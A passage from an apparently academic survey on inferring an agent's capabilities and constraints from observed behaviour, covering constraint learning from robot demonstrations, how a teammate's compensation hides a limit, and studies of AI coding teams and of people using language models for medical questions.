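In the version of the method without noise, the expert keeps a weight for each level of look-ahead. After each move by its partner, it works out which moves would have been best at each level. It sets a level's weight to zero if the actual move was not among that level's best moves, and divides the weight by n if the move was one of n equally good ones. For the fire game, where the players estimate the value of moves by random sampling, Jin and colleagues use a softer rule that lowers a level's weight without reducing it to zero.

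Suppose a deep searcher would always choose a particular move, while a shallow searcher would rate it equal to one other move and choose it half the time. Seeing the partner make that move doubles the odds that the partner is a deep searcher. If both kinds of searcher would always choose it, the odds stay the same. Jin and colleagues note that even a correct calculation need not converge on the partner's true capability. In a corridor where deep and shallow search always lead to the same step, the partner's moves cannot distinguish the two levels while the players remain there.

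The observer's own level also limits what it can infer. A player that searches two moves ahead cannot work out what an expert would do, so it can compare its partner's moves only with those that players up to its own level would choose. If its partner makes a move that none of these players would choose, it can conclude that the partner is more able than it is, but not by how much, so it again has only a lower bound on the partner's ability.

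These results depend heavily on knowing the rewards. Without that knowledge, an observer could not tell the novice from an expert who hated fire for its own sake, because both would have moved the figure back. In cooperative checkers, where the rewards were also known, final estimates of a partner's look-ahead were typically off by about one move, with true depths of 2, 4, 6 or 8. The practical gain was small. Over 960 games against teams whose expert didn't estimate its partner's level, teams whose expert did won 3.3 per cent more of the games than they lost.

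### Three ways to resist the argument

Demonstrations often record failed attempts as well as successful choices. People reach for a shelf and miss, and robots start movements that they can't complete. These attempts help the observer only if the agent wanted the option it didn't use. In the two-option case, suppose that an agent that prefers B but can't do it tries B, fails, and then does A. The observer can recognise this agent from its failed attempt. But if the agent does A without trying B, two combinations remain. The agent prefers A in both and can do B in only one, so the probability that B was impossible is again 1/2.

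Failed attempts also help only if the agent doesn't already know its limits. Someone who knows her knee is bad leaves the basket alone, so an observer sees no failure. Ye and colleagues assume that the damaged arm chooses only among movements available to it, and the partner in Tisnikar and colleagues' study already knows its own abilities, so neither observer can count on informative failures. When an agent does fail, that doesn't prove it lacks the ability, since good golfers miss easy putts and some people fail on purpose.

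Another reply is that the observer may know the agent's goal. This is often true, and it is the main way round the problem. If the two-option agent is certain to prefer B, then its doing A proves that it couldn't do B. The premises are still true, but the observer is no longer relying on behaviour alone. In less simple cases, the observer must also assume something about the agent's beliefs and how it chooses.

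A third reply is to accept that several explanations fit the behaviour and choose the simplest, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, tested this proposal for preferences. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so a shortage of data can't be the problem. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function states how much the person values each action in each state. The planner turns any reward function into a way of behaving, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

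Without further assumptions, any reward function fits the observed behaviour. A person's planner might ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour, whatever the person values.

Such a planner looks absurd, and one would expect a preference for simplicity to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. On this measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

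- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person dislikes doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can construct each of these three explanations from the behaviour. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than these three. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well. A person who pursues certain goals with reasonable skill would behave identically to someone who has exactly the opposite goals and gets every decision backwards. The second description is hardly longer than the first, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the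 goals and one to the decision-making.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. They prove their results about the absurd explanations, but the proofs depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. One could design a language in which the sensible account is very short, so the proofs require a "reasonable" language in which a few basic operations have short programs.

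These results concern preferences and apply to an observer who already knows which actions are available, so they do not directly prove anything about ability. But the same construction works if the available actions are unknown too. Any set of abilities that includes everything the person did will fit her behaviour perfectly when combined with a planner that always produces what she did.

Preferring simple explanations again helps little. One simple explanation is that in each situation the person can do only what she does, which is the least ability that fits her behaviour and makes her goals irrelevant. Another is that she can do everything, which is the most ability that fits, and values doing exactly what she does. A short program can produce either explanation from the same record of her behaviour.

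Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always tell us whether an agent is unable to do something or dislikes doing it. Suppose a robot arm never uses a hundred different postures, all of which require its third joint to bend below the same angle. One worn joint is a much simpler explanation than a hundred separate dislikes, so we have good reason to reject the hundred dislikes. But a single dislike of bending the third joint that far is just as simple as the worn joint. To prefer the worn joint, we have to know something about arms, such as that joints wear out and that nobody programs a controller to avoid that angle.

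In one respect, ability is easier to infer from behaviour than preference is. Once we have seen a person do something, we can rule out every capability profile on which she couldn't have done it, but we can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about how she chooses. Her behaviour can stay the same when all her goals are reversed, provided her way of choosing is reversed too. But if she carried a basket, she must have been able to lift it, whatever her way of choosing.

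Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference about other people is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. Such assumptions are hard to test for preferences, because people disagree about what counts as rational and even change their own minds about it. An observer of robot arms can test its assumptions more easily, by recording the same tasks done by arms that an engineer has found to be undamaged and checking how often they leave the doubtful posture unused.

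## When an unused option is evidence of a limit

An observer who knows what an agent wants, and how reliably it chooses, can learn about its abilities from the options it leaves unused. Suppose the target agent takes the better of two available options 90 per cent of the time. Option B would serve its goal better than option A, but it does A. If B is impossible, the agent was certain to do A. If B is available, doing A was a mistake with a probability of only 0.1. From even odds, the probability that B is impossible becomes:

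(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

If B is the better option, a second independent refusal raises the probability that the agent cannot do B to 0.99. But if B is the worse option, an agent that could do B would still do A 90 per cent of the time, so one refusal raises the probability only to 0.53. It takes 22 independent refusals of a worse option to match the evidence from one refusal of a better one.

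The observer therefore has to find options that would have been better for the agent and work out what might have ruled them out. For an arm carrying a beam, the options are countless trajectories. Roboticists developed the main methods for this between 2018 and 2023. They usually speak of *constraints*, which are any conditions a trajectory has to satisfy, whether they come from a wall, a traffic law or a weak motor.

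### Looking for cheaper trajectories

The 2018 algorithm of Chou and colleagues assumes that the observer knows the cost the agent is trying to minimise, how actions change the state, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal. The observer doesn't know which states are forbidden.

The observer takes a demonstration and looks for trajectories that satisfy every known constraint, reach the same goal and do better on the measure the agent was optimizing. An agent that chose optimally would have taken one of these if it could, so each must break the unknown constraint somewhere. There are usually infinitely many, so the algorithm samples them. It treats a whole trajectory as one point in a space with many dimensions, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of better trajectories, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly.

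The next step is to divide the space of states into cells and give each cell a 1 if it is forbidden and a 0 if it is allowed. The values have to follow two rules:

- The cells along a demonstration add up to 0, because the agent went through all of them.
- The cells along a cheaper trajectory add up to at least 1, because something on it is forbidden.

Software for whole-number problems then searches for values that satisfy both rules. Many sets of values usually do, so to check whether a particular cell is forbidden in all of them, the observer declares it allowed and runs the search again. If no solution remains, the cell must be forbidden.

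A long trajectory that is better than the demonstration by the agent's objective is weak evidence, since the forbidden cell could be anywhere along it. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short pieces of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If a better trajectory differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point is forbidden.

They illustrate the gain on a 5-by-5 grid, where an agent takes the shortest path around a U-shaped forbidden region. At the start, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible forbidden sets. After four demonstrations, 256 sets are consistent with the cells the agent visited, but only 3 of those also block every shorter path. These three differ only in two cells. No task has a shortcut that passes through just one of the two, so the observer can tell that at least one is forbidden but never which.

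### How far into a forbidden region the evidence reaches

Chou and colleagues also prove that, however many demonstrations an observer sees, it can be certain only about an outer shell of the forbidden region, one step deep. To be sure that a state is forbidden, the observer needs a trajectory through it that is better than the demonstrated one by the agent's objective, and on which every other state is allowed. The states just before and after the forbidden state are then allowed, so it is at most one step from the permitted area.

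Suppose a robot moves at most 0.5 metres per step, and the forbidden region is a square with sides of 4 metres. The part more than 0.5 metres from the edge is a square with sides of 3 metres. The observer can be certain about at most 16 − 9 = 7 of the 16 square metres. With steps of 0.25 metres, this falls to 3.75 square metres, and with continuous movement only the edge remains.

The cost function can shrink the shell further. If the agent minimises path length, the observer learns little about the area beside a long straight edge, because no shortcut enters that area at only one point.

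This is a smaller problem for a joint limit than for an obstacle. An obstacle could be hollow, but a joint that is stopped at 50 degrees on its way down cannot reach 40 degrees, because it would have to pass through the angles in between. An observer who can assume this only needs to find the edge of the forbidden range. In one of Chou and colleagues' tests, a robot slips if the ground is too steep. They described the forbidden set by slope instead of location and, using a grid of slopes 0.005 apart, recovered the true maximum slope of 0.05 exactly from a single path.

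The proof that a lower-cost trajectory is forbidden also requires the agent to choose optimally. Suppose a demonstration cost 110 and the observer knows only that the agent comes within 10 per cent of the lowest possible cost. The optimum could then be as low as 100, so only trajectories that cost less than 100 are certainly forbidden. Those that cost between 100 and 110 may be allowed, and the agent may simply have missed them. In an experiment with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory at 90 per cent of the driver's cost as certainly forbidden and one at 95 per cent as forbidden with a probability of 0.5. The error in the recovered region was the largest in any of their experiments.

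### Choosing the most likely constraint

Two forbidden sets can both fit the recordings even if one is far more plausible than the other. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by likelihood. In their choice rule, a trajectory's probability is proportional to e^(β × reward), the same form Evans and colleagues use, with β in place of α. A constraint removes some trajectories and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing anything the agent did.

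Suppose an agent has three routes to its goal and takes the second in every recording. An agent without constraints would take the first, second and third routes with probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the second route |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.38 |
| First | 0.93 |
| First and third | 1 |

Assuming that the first route is forbidden explains the recordings well. Assuming that the third is forbidden too explains them slightly better, although hardly anyone would have taken that route anyway. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any constraint is possible, the most likely one always forbids every combination of state and action that is missing from the recordings.

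One way to avoid this is to consider only a short list of plausible constraints, as Ye and colleagues do with their 172 profiles. Scobee and Sastry instead add simple constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. They measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the second route. Forbidding the first route lowers it from 0.99 to 0.08, and forbidding the third as well would lower it by only the remaining 0.08. This is below their threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would forbid only the first route.

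In a test, simulated agents travelled from the bottom left corner of a 9-by-9 grid to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found several true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right would almost never have made that move even without the ban, so its absence was little evidence of one.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They used recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle to estimate what the walkers were trying to minimise. The algorithm detected the obstacle, though it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. An observer of a damaged arm could use recordings from before the damage in the same way.

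### Why one task is rarely enough

A stopping rule limits the number of false constraints, but it adds no information about places the agent had no reason to go. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) get that information from demonstrations of several tasks in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*.

Their method alternates between two programs. The first looks for the behaviour with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint. The second adjusts the constraint to penalise this behaviour more than the expert's. If the first program finds a rewarding shortcut that the expert avoided, the second forbids it. But learning programs like the first usually also try things at random, so they have some chance of visiting every state they can reach. The second program can then improve its score by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit. A robot that learned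 this way from someone making toast might treat the fridge as forbidden.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to record the expert on many tasks that have different rewards but share the same constraint. An action the expert has no reason to take in one task may be the best choice in another, and seeing it once shows that it is allowed. They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different starting points and goals. A neural network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

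One task can be enough if the observer already knows what form the constraint takes. Kim and colleagues recovered the robot's speed limit from a single task when they allowed only constraints that were a linear function of its speed.

They also prove how much data would identify a constraint without such help. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy's behaviour can be described by |S| × |A| numbers, which record how often it takes each action in each state. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with |S| × |A| dimensions. The constraint is a flat boundary in this space, with the permitted policies on one side. Just as three points fix a plane in three-dimensional space, |S| × |A| distinct optimal policies fix the boundary, provided they all lie on it and none is a mixture of the others. For a grid of 25 cells with eight moves in each, that is 200 expert policies.

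An expert's policy lies on the boundary when the expert could have earned a higher reward without the constraint. If the expert's preferred behaviour is well within the permitted region, we learn only that the boundary is somewhere further out.

Kim and colleagues consider full identification too ambitious for most purposes. If the recorded tasks are random draws from a larger collection, a robot can learn a constraint that works well on average for other tasks from that collection. The number of recorded tasks this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a different collection of tasks. In the beam case, the new task has obstacles and the recorded ones don't, so a limit that never mattered in the recordings may matter now.

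### Binding limits

A limit affects behaviour only if it is *binding*, meaning that the agent or its team would have acted differently without it. The ban on moving up and to the left hardly affected agents that were heading right, and an expert who stays well inside a boundary would do the same if the boundary were further away.

In optimisation theory, you can calculate whether a constraint is binding from its Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how fast the quantity being minimised would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the standard conditions that a locally optimal trajectory satisfies. One of them is that a constraint's multiplier is zero unless the constraint is *tight*, meaning that the trajectory goes right up to it.

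Suppose the best angle for an arm's third joint in some task is 30 degrees, and the loss at angle θ is (θ − 30)². If the joint cannot go below 50 degrees, the arm does best by stopping at 50. The loss there is 400, and the multiplier is 2 × (50 − 30) = 40, so lowering the limit by one degree would reduce the loss by about 40. An observer who knows the loss function can infer that the limit is at 50, because nothing else in the task would make the joint stop there.

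Now suppose the lower limit is at 20 degrees. The joint goes to 30 and the multiplier is zero. The movement would be the same if the limit were at 0 or 10 degrees, so the observer learns only that the limit is no higher than 30. Recording the same task again wouldn't help, but the limit would be binding in a task whose best angle is 10 degrees, so the choice of tasks can matter more than the number of recordings.

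A limit at exactly 30 degrees would be tight but not binding, since the joint would have stopped there anyway. For agents that make mistakes, binding is also a matter of degree. Such an agent may occasionally choose a poor option by accident, so a limit that rules out that option changes its behaviour a little. This is why refusing the worse option in the first example raised the probability of a limit from 0.50 to 0.53.

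### Limits of the task and limits of the agent

The options missing from a record do not show whether a limit belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their algorithm treats both as the same kind of constraint.

Changing the car or the road distinguishes the two limits. On a road without a speed limit, the same car is allowed to go faster than 100 km/h but still cannot accelerate harder. A more powerful car on the original road can accelerate harder but still has to obey the speed limit. Changing only the task does not distinguish them, because both limits are present in every task.

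A single learned constraint can also mix the two. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which an agent has already failed from the larger set in which it can no longer avoid failing. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a driver who never hits the wall is never within 40 metres of it at that speed.

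An observer might conclude that the driver avoids the wall, or that she avoids being within 40 metres of it at 20 m/s. Qadri and colleagues prove that the two rules lead to the same optimal behaviour, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish them. They also prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' method recovers the second rule, which depends on the car's brakes. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres to stop, so a constraint learned from the first car would make it brake much too early. A constraint learned from the second car would let the first one crash.

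This is a drawback for someone trying to reuse a safety rule on another robot, but it is useful to an observer who wants to know what the first car can do. If the observer knows where the wall is and that the driver brakes as late as she safely can, the distance at which she starts braking shows how strong the brakes are.

### Costs, habits and ignorance that look like limits

Every inference above relies on the observer knowing what the agent wants. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function for this reason. They point out that if a constraint could also be a penalty in the agent's cost function, it becomes unclear whether a movement avoids the penalty or serves the agent's other aims.

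*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) states the problem exactly for agents whose states change linearly and whose costs are quadratic. The agents are in equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own behaviour. If linear constraints apply to their average trajectory, the same behaviour is also an equilibrium without constraints when each agent's cost includes an extra linear term. The size of this term comes from the constraint's multiplier.

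The joint that stops at 50 degrees shows how this works. Its multiplier was 40. Suppose the joint has no limit at all, but each further degree of bending adds 40 to the cost, perhaps because the arm's designer wanted to reduce wear. The lowest total cost is again at 50 degrees. The two explanations separate when the task changes:

| Best angle for the task alone | Joint with a limit at 50° | Joint with the extra cost |
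|---|---|---|
| 30° | 50° | 50° |
| 10° | 50° | 30° |
| 60° | 60° | 80° |

We can distinguish a steady penalty like this one from a limit by observing a second task. That would not work for a penalty that was zero above 50 degrees and enormous below it, because the joint would stop at the same angle as a limited joint in every task. An absolute aversion, like that of Lehrer's man to the red sweets, has this form.

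Habits have a similar effect. In the first example, two refusals of B, the better option, gave a probability of 0.99 that B was impossible. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that an agent able to do B has a fixed habit of avoiding it. After two refusals, the probability that B was impossible is then only 0.90, and further refusals cannot raise it above 0.91.

Testing the agent on new tasks helps if a habit of avoiding the movement would be specific to one task. If an able agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of such a habit on each task, one refusal on each of two tasks makes the probability that the agent cannot make the movement about 0.97, and one on each of five makes it more than 0.999. An able agent is unlikely to have five unrelated habits of avoiding the same movement.

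An agent can be unaware of the same option in every task. A person who doesn't know that a door leads to the garden will walk around the house on every errand. An algorithm that searches for shorter routes will find the one through the door each time and classify it as forbidden. If an observer starts at even odds that she can use the door, and there was a 10 per cent chance that she didn't know about it, the probability that she can't use it should never rise above 0.91. An observer who overlooks this possibility will be almost certain after five errands that she can't use the door.

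### Better options when several agents choose

When there is more than one agent, an observer who knows the goal must still decide what counts as a better option. Suppose two arms carrying a beam can pass a post on the left, for a penalty of 10, or on the right, for a penalty of 8. Hitting the post carries a penalty of 100. The arms go left. Going right together would have been better, but neither arm could have gained by steering right alone, because the beam would have hit the post. An observer who treats the pair as a single optimal agent would conclude that at least one arm couldn't steer right, when both might have been able to.

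*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) avoids this error by making the weaker assumption that the recorded agents are at a local Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, no agent could lower its own cost by making a small change to its trajectory while the others kept to theirs. Under this assumption, an unused route is not evidence of a constraint if taking it would require a large change, or a change by two agents together, even if the route is much better.

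The observer knows each agent's objective and the general form of the constraint, such as a minimum distance between two robots, but not its exact size. It writes the optimality conditions for every agent in every recording and keeps every size that satisfies them. If the assumptions hold, the true size is among those kept. A trajectory that every remaining size permits is then certainly safe, one that every remaining size forbids is certainly unsafe, and the rest are undecided. A robot can plan with the whole set of remaining sizes instead of a single best guess.

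Zhang, Chiu and Chou also prove that some constraints are impossible to learn this way. Suppose two robots must stay at least some unknown distance apart, but walls keep them at least 2 metres from each other. Any required distance below 2 metres leads to the same equilibria, so the observer can't identify the correct one from any number of recordings. A constraint can therefore fail to bind because of the other constraints on the group, even if the agents would like to be closer together.

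In simulations, the method recovered the true constraints for robots that had to avoid collisions, stay close together or keep each other in view. Inferring a collision constraint took 0.03 seconds for two robots and 6.24 seconds for 100. A method designed for single agents failed to recover the constraints accurately. The recordings were favourable because Zhang, Chiu and Chou generated demonstrations in which the unknown constraint was active. Someone given a set of recordings doesn't know whether the constraint was active in them. With real wheeled robots, whose movements were not perfectly optimal, the method recovered a box-shaped constraint less accurately.

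Their experiments also differ from the beam case in what is known at the start. Each agent's own dynamics and control limits are given, and the task is to infer a rule that governs the agents' positions relative to one another. In the beam case, the third robot knows how the beam connects the two arms and has to find out what one of the arms cannot do.

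## How a teammate's help hides a limit

When a damaged joint reaches its limit, the healthy arm often compensates and keeps the beam from stopping or lurching, which makes the damage harder to notice. Whether a movement counts as compensation depends on how the healthy arm would have behaved with an undamaged partner, and the observer has no recording of that pair for comparison.

A teammate can compensate for a fault without knowing about it. A controller that keeps a beam on its planned path pushes harder whenever the beam lags, whatever the cause. People do the same when they take more of a sofa's weight because the other end is dropping.

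### Forms of compensation

A teammate can make up for a target agent's limits in several ways, and each leaves evidence in different records. It can push harder when the agent pushes weakly. It can take over a subtask, as the household robot does when it carries the laundry basket upstairs, or choose a route that avoids a movement the agent can't make. It can also correct the agent's mistakes afterwards, like a programmer who fixes a colleague's code before anyone runs it.

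| Form | Outcome | Target agent's actions | Teammate's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting a weak push | No trace if the offset is complete | A smaller push, possibly within the normal range | A larger push |
| Taking over a subtask | The job gets done, perhaps more slowly | The subtask is missing | An additional subtask |
| Choosing an easier route | Arrival at the goal, perhaps later or by a longer path | Ordinary movements | Steering away from the shorter route |
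| Correcting errors afterwards | A normal final result, with a temporary error before it | The error | The correction |

A teammate's correction leaves the clearest sign in the target agent's own actions, but only if the record includes the intermediate steps. Someone who sees only the finished code can't tell that it once contained a mistake. When a teammate provides an easier route, the help is harder to detect because the target agent does nothing unusual.

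These traces also have other explanations. The robot may carry the basket because it is closer to the stairs, and a pair may take a longer route because the floor is smoother.

### What the beam's motion reveals

Suppose two robots move a beam lengthwise. The teammate pushes from behind, and the target agent pulls from the front along the same line. The beam needs a total force of 10 newtons. Each robot can supply 5, the teammate can supply 6 and the target agent 4, or the teammate can supply all 10. The beam moves identically in all three cases.

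This follows from Newton's second law, by which the acceleration of a rigid object depends on its mass and the total force on it. If the beam has a mass of 20 kilograms and friction is negligible, 10 newtons accelerate it at 0.5 metres per second squared. An observer who knows the mass and films the beam can calculate the total force of 10 newtons, but this gives only one equation, x + y = 10, for two unknown forces.

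This works so simply only when the forces act along the same line, because forces can also turn an object. Suppose the robots instead push the beam sideways, each 1 metre from its centre, on opposite sides. Forces of 6 and 4 newtons then produce a torque, or turning effect, of (6 × 1) − (4 × 1) = 2 newton metres, and the beam starts to rotate. The observer could tell from the rotation that one end was getting a stronger push. However, a robot with a firm grip can also twist the beam. If the two robots' grips together apply 2 newton metres in the opposite direction, the beam moves straight again and the observer loses this clue.

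*A Generalized Theory of Load Distribution in Redundantly-actuated Robotic Systems* (Flight and Gosselin, 2026) sets out the general case. In three dimensions, a firm grip can apply three components of force and three of torque. It therefore takes 12 numbers to describe what two arms apply, but only six to describe the total force and torque on the beam, so even a perfect film of the beam leaves six undetermined.

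The undetermined part consists of *internal forces*. *Cooperative Manipulation via Internal Force Regulation* (Verginis, Zelazo and Dimarogonas, 2019) describes these as forces at the grasping points that do not contribute to the object's motion. Suppose the teammate pushes forwards with 13 newtons and the target agent pushes backwards with 3. The total is still 10, so the beam moves as before, but the robots are now squeezing it between them. The observer can't even tell from the motion alone whether the target agent was helping.

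In the usual notation, a *grasp matrix* G converts the list of applied forces, h, into the total, Gh. Internal forces are the combinations for which Gh = 0. When both robots act along one line, G adds their forces, so the internal forces are the pairs (k, −k). Changing the forces from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4 adds the pair (1, −1), which changes each robot's share but not the total.

Roboticists disagree about how much of an uneven split to call internal, and Flight and Gosselin report that decades of research have produced no consensus. Under a definition that Kumar and Waldron proposed in 1988, two forces along the line between the hands are free of interaction only if they are equal, so a split of 6 and 4 does not qualify. The choice of definition makes no difference to someone filming the beam, because the total is the same for every split.

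Internal forces can still damage the object, wear out equipment and use up force that an arm needs for the task. A force sensor at each grip would measure these forces and show how much each robot was contributing.

### Measuring the target agent's push

Suppose the observer has such a sensor and finds that the target agent pulled with 4 newtons while the teammate supplied 6. The most that the target agent can pull might be 4, 6 or 10 newtons:

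- If it is 4, the target agent did all it could and the teammate had to supply the rest.
- If it is 6, the pair could have shared the load equally, but the teammate took a little more.
- If it is 10, the target agent could have moved the beam alone.

The measurement shows only that the target agent's maximum was at least 4 newtons. This matters if the third robot takes the teammate's place and can push with at most 5 newtons. With a target agent whose maximum is 4, the new pair can supply only 9 of the 10 newtons needed. If the target agent's maximum is 6 or 10, the pair can supply all 10.

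A behaviour model can help reveal a limit. If unimpaired robots nearly always share a load equally, a pull of 4 instead of 5 is good evidence of a limit. But if their shares often vary between 3 and 7, a pull of 4 looks normal. Even if the robots share this load equally, a robot with a maximum of 6 and one with a maximum of 10 would both pull 5, because neither limit is binding. Recording more carries of the same beam would not show which maximum a robot has, but a beam that needed 14 newtons might.

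When a teammate compensates completely for an agent's limit, the outcome is equally probable whether or not the limit exists, so it provides no evidence about the limit. If the pair delivers the beam in 95 per cent of attempts either way, the likelihood ratio for a successful delivery is 1, and the observer's odds don't change. The target agent's own actions may also look normal. Incomplete compensation does leave evidence in the outcome. If the pair exerts only 9 newtons, the beam moves too slowly, which shows that the pair fell short but not which robot was responsible.

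The second part uses "may" because the target agent's own actions are sometimes enough to identify its limits. In the rod-pushing simulations of Ye and colleagues, eight demonstrations were enough to identify the target agent's range of directions from its own pushes. With fewer demonstrations, and with jointed arms, the teammate's actions improved the estimate. Compensation can therefore hide a limit in one record and provide evidence of it in another.

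### Poor teamwork can hide ability

A teammate can also make an able agent look weak. If the target agent pulls with 10 newtons and the teammate drags backwards with 4, the beam moves as if pulled with 6. An observer who assumes the two robots shared the work equally would credit the target agent with 3. The expert player in the fire game had the same problem, because its novice partner undid its moves and the pair scored worse than two novices.

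*CooperBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks for AI coding agents, measures this effect. It compares a single agent that adds two features to a program with two agents that add one feature each and have to make their changes fit together. The pairs succeeded less often than the single agents with every model tested, and letting the pairs exchange messages did not raise their success rate. In a further test, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

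Some of that decline might have nothing to do with coordination. If each additional agent added a feature that could fail independently, and each feature were as likely to succeed as in the two-agent teams, success would fall to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The measured rates are lower. *CooperBench* offers the explanation that larger teams have more to keep track of and more chances to make inconsistent plans, but this is a hypothesis.

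*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies agents that receive separate requests from different people. Some requests are compatible but need a shared interface, while others require incompatible edits to the same code. A single agent given all the requests solved most of the tasks, but agents working in parallel did substantially worse. Telling an agent that another agent existed did not help significantly. Giving the agents a communication channel recovered only a small part of the loss.

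In both studies, the single-agent condition shows that many of the team failures were not due to an inability to write the code. An observer who saw only the teams would underestimate the agents as programmers, but not necessarily as teammates, because working out what a partner is doing is also an ability, and a single agent doesn't need it. This comparison is possible only because one agent can do the whole job. If the task were to lift a beam too heavy for one arm, the observer would have to change the teammate instead.

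### Able models and unsuccessful users

The same masking occurs when people work with AI systems. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever sources they normally would at home. Participants read descriptions of patients, chose what kind of care each patient needed, and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

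When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

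The transcripts show where the ability was lost. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model. One reason was that users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message described the case only partially, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones.

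Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, so the same medical assistants looked much more capable than they had with human users.

Random assignment makes the comparison between people with and without a model fairly strong. The comparison between the models alone and the models with users is harder to interpret, because the task changed as well. A model that diagnoses well from a complete written case may be poor at finding out what a worried person has left unsaid. The 94.9 per cent therefore measures an ability that did not show in the users' results, but not the ability to conduct a medical consultation. The study also used models from 2024 and invented patients, so the gap may differ for newer models and people who are actually ill.

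### Help that hides what a person can do alone

Assistance can also hide what a person can do alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model chose the correct leading diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. In that case, 85.3 per cent of the assisted students gave the correct diagnosis, and none of the unassisted students did.

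Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, so the control group's answers suggest that most of the assisted students probably couldn't have recognised the disease on their own. A teacher who saw only the assisted answers might conclude that most of them could. The comparison only gives an estimate for the group, and can't show which of the students who answered correctly with the model would have done so without it.

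In the beam case, the healthy arm's help doesn't change the fault, but help may change a person's ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months after its introduction with those from the three months before.

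Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software, the rate in the same later period was 25.3 per cent, and the fall from 28.4 per cent was not statistically significant. A centre that tracked only its assisted examinations after the software arrived would have missed the larger fall in unaided detection.

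The design cannot show that the software caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the earlier or later period. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. Poland had also suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

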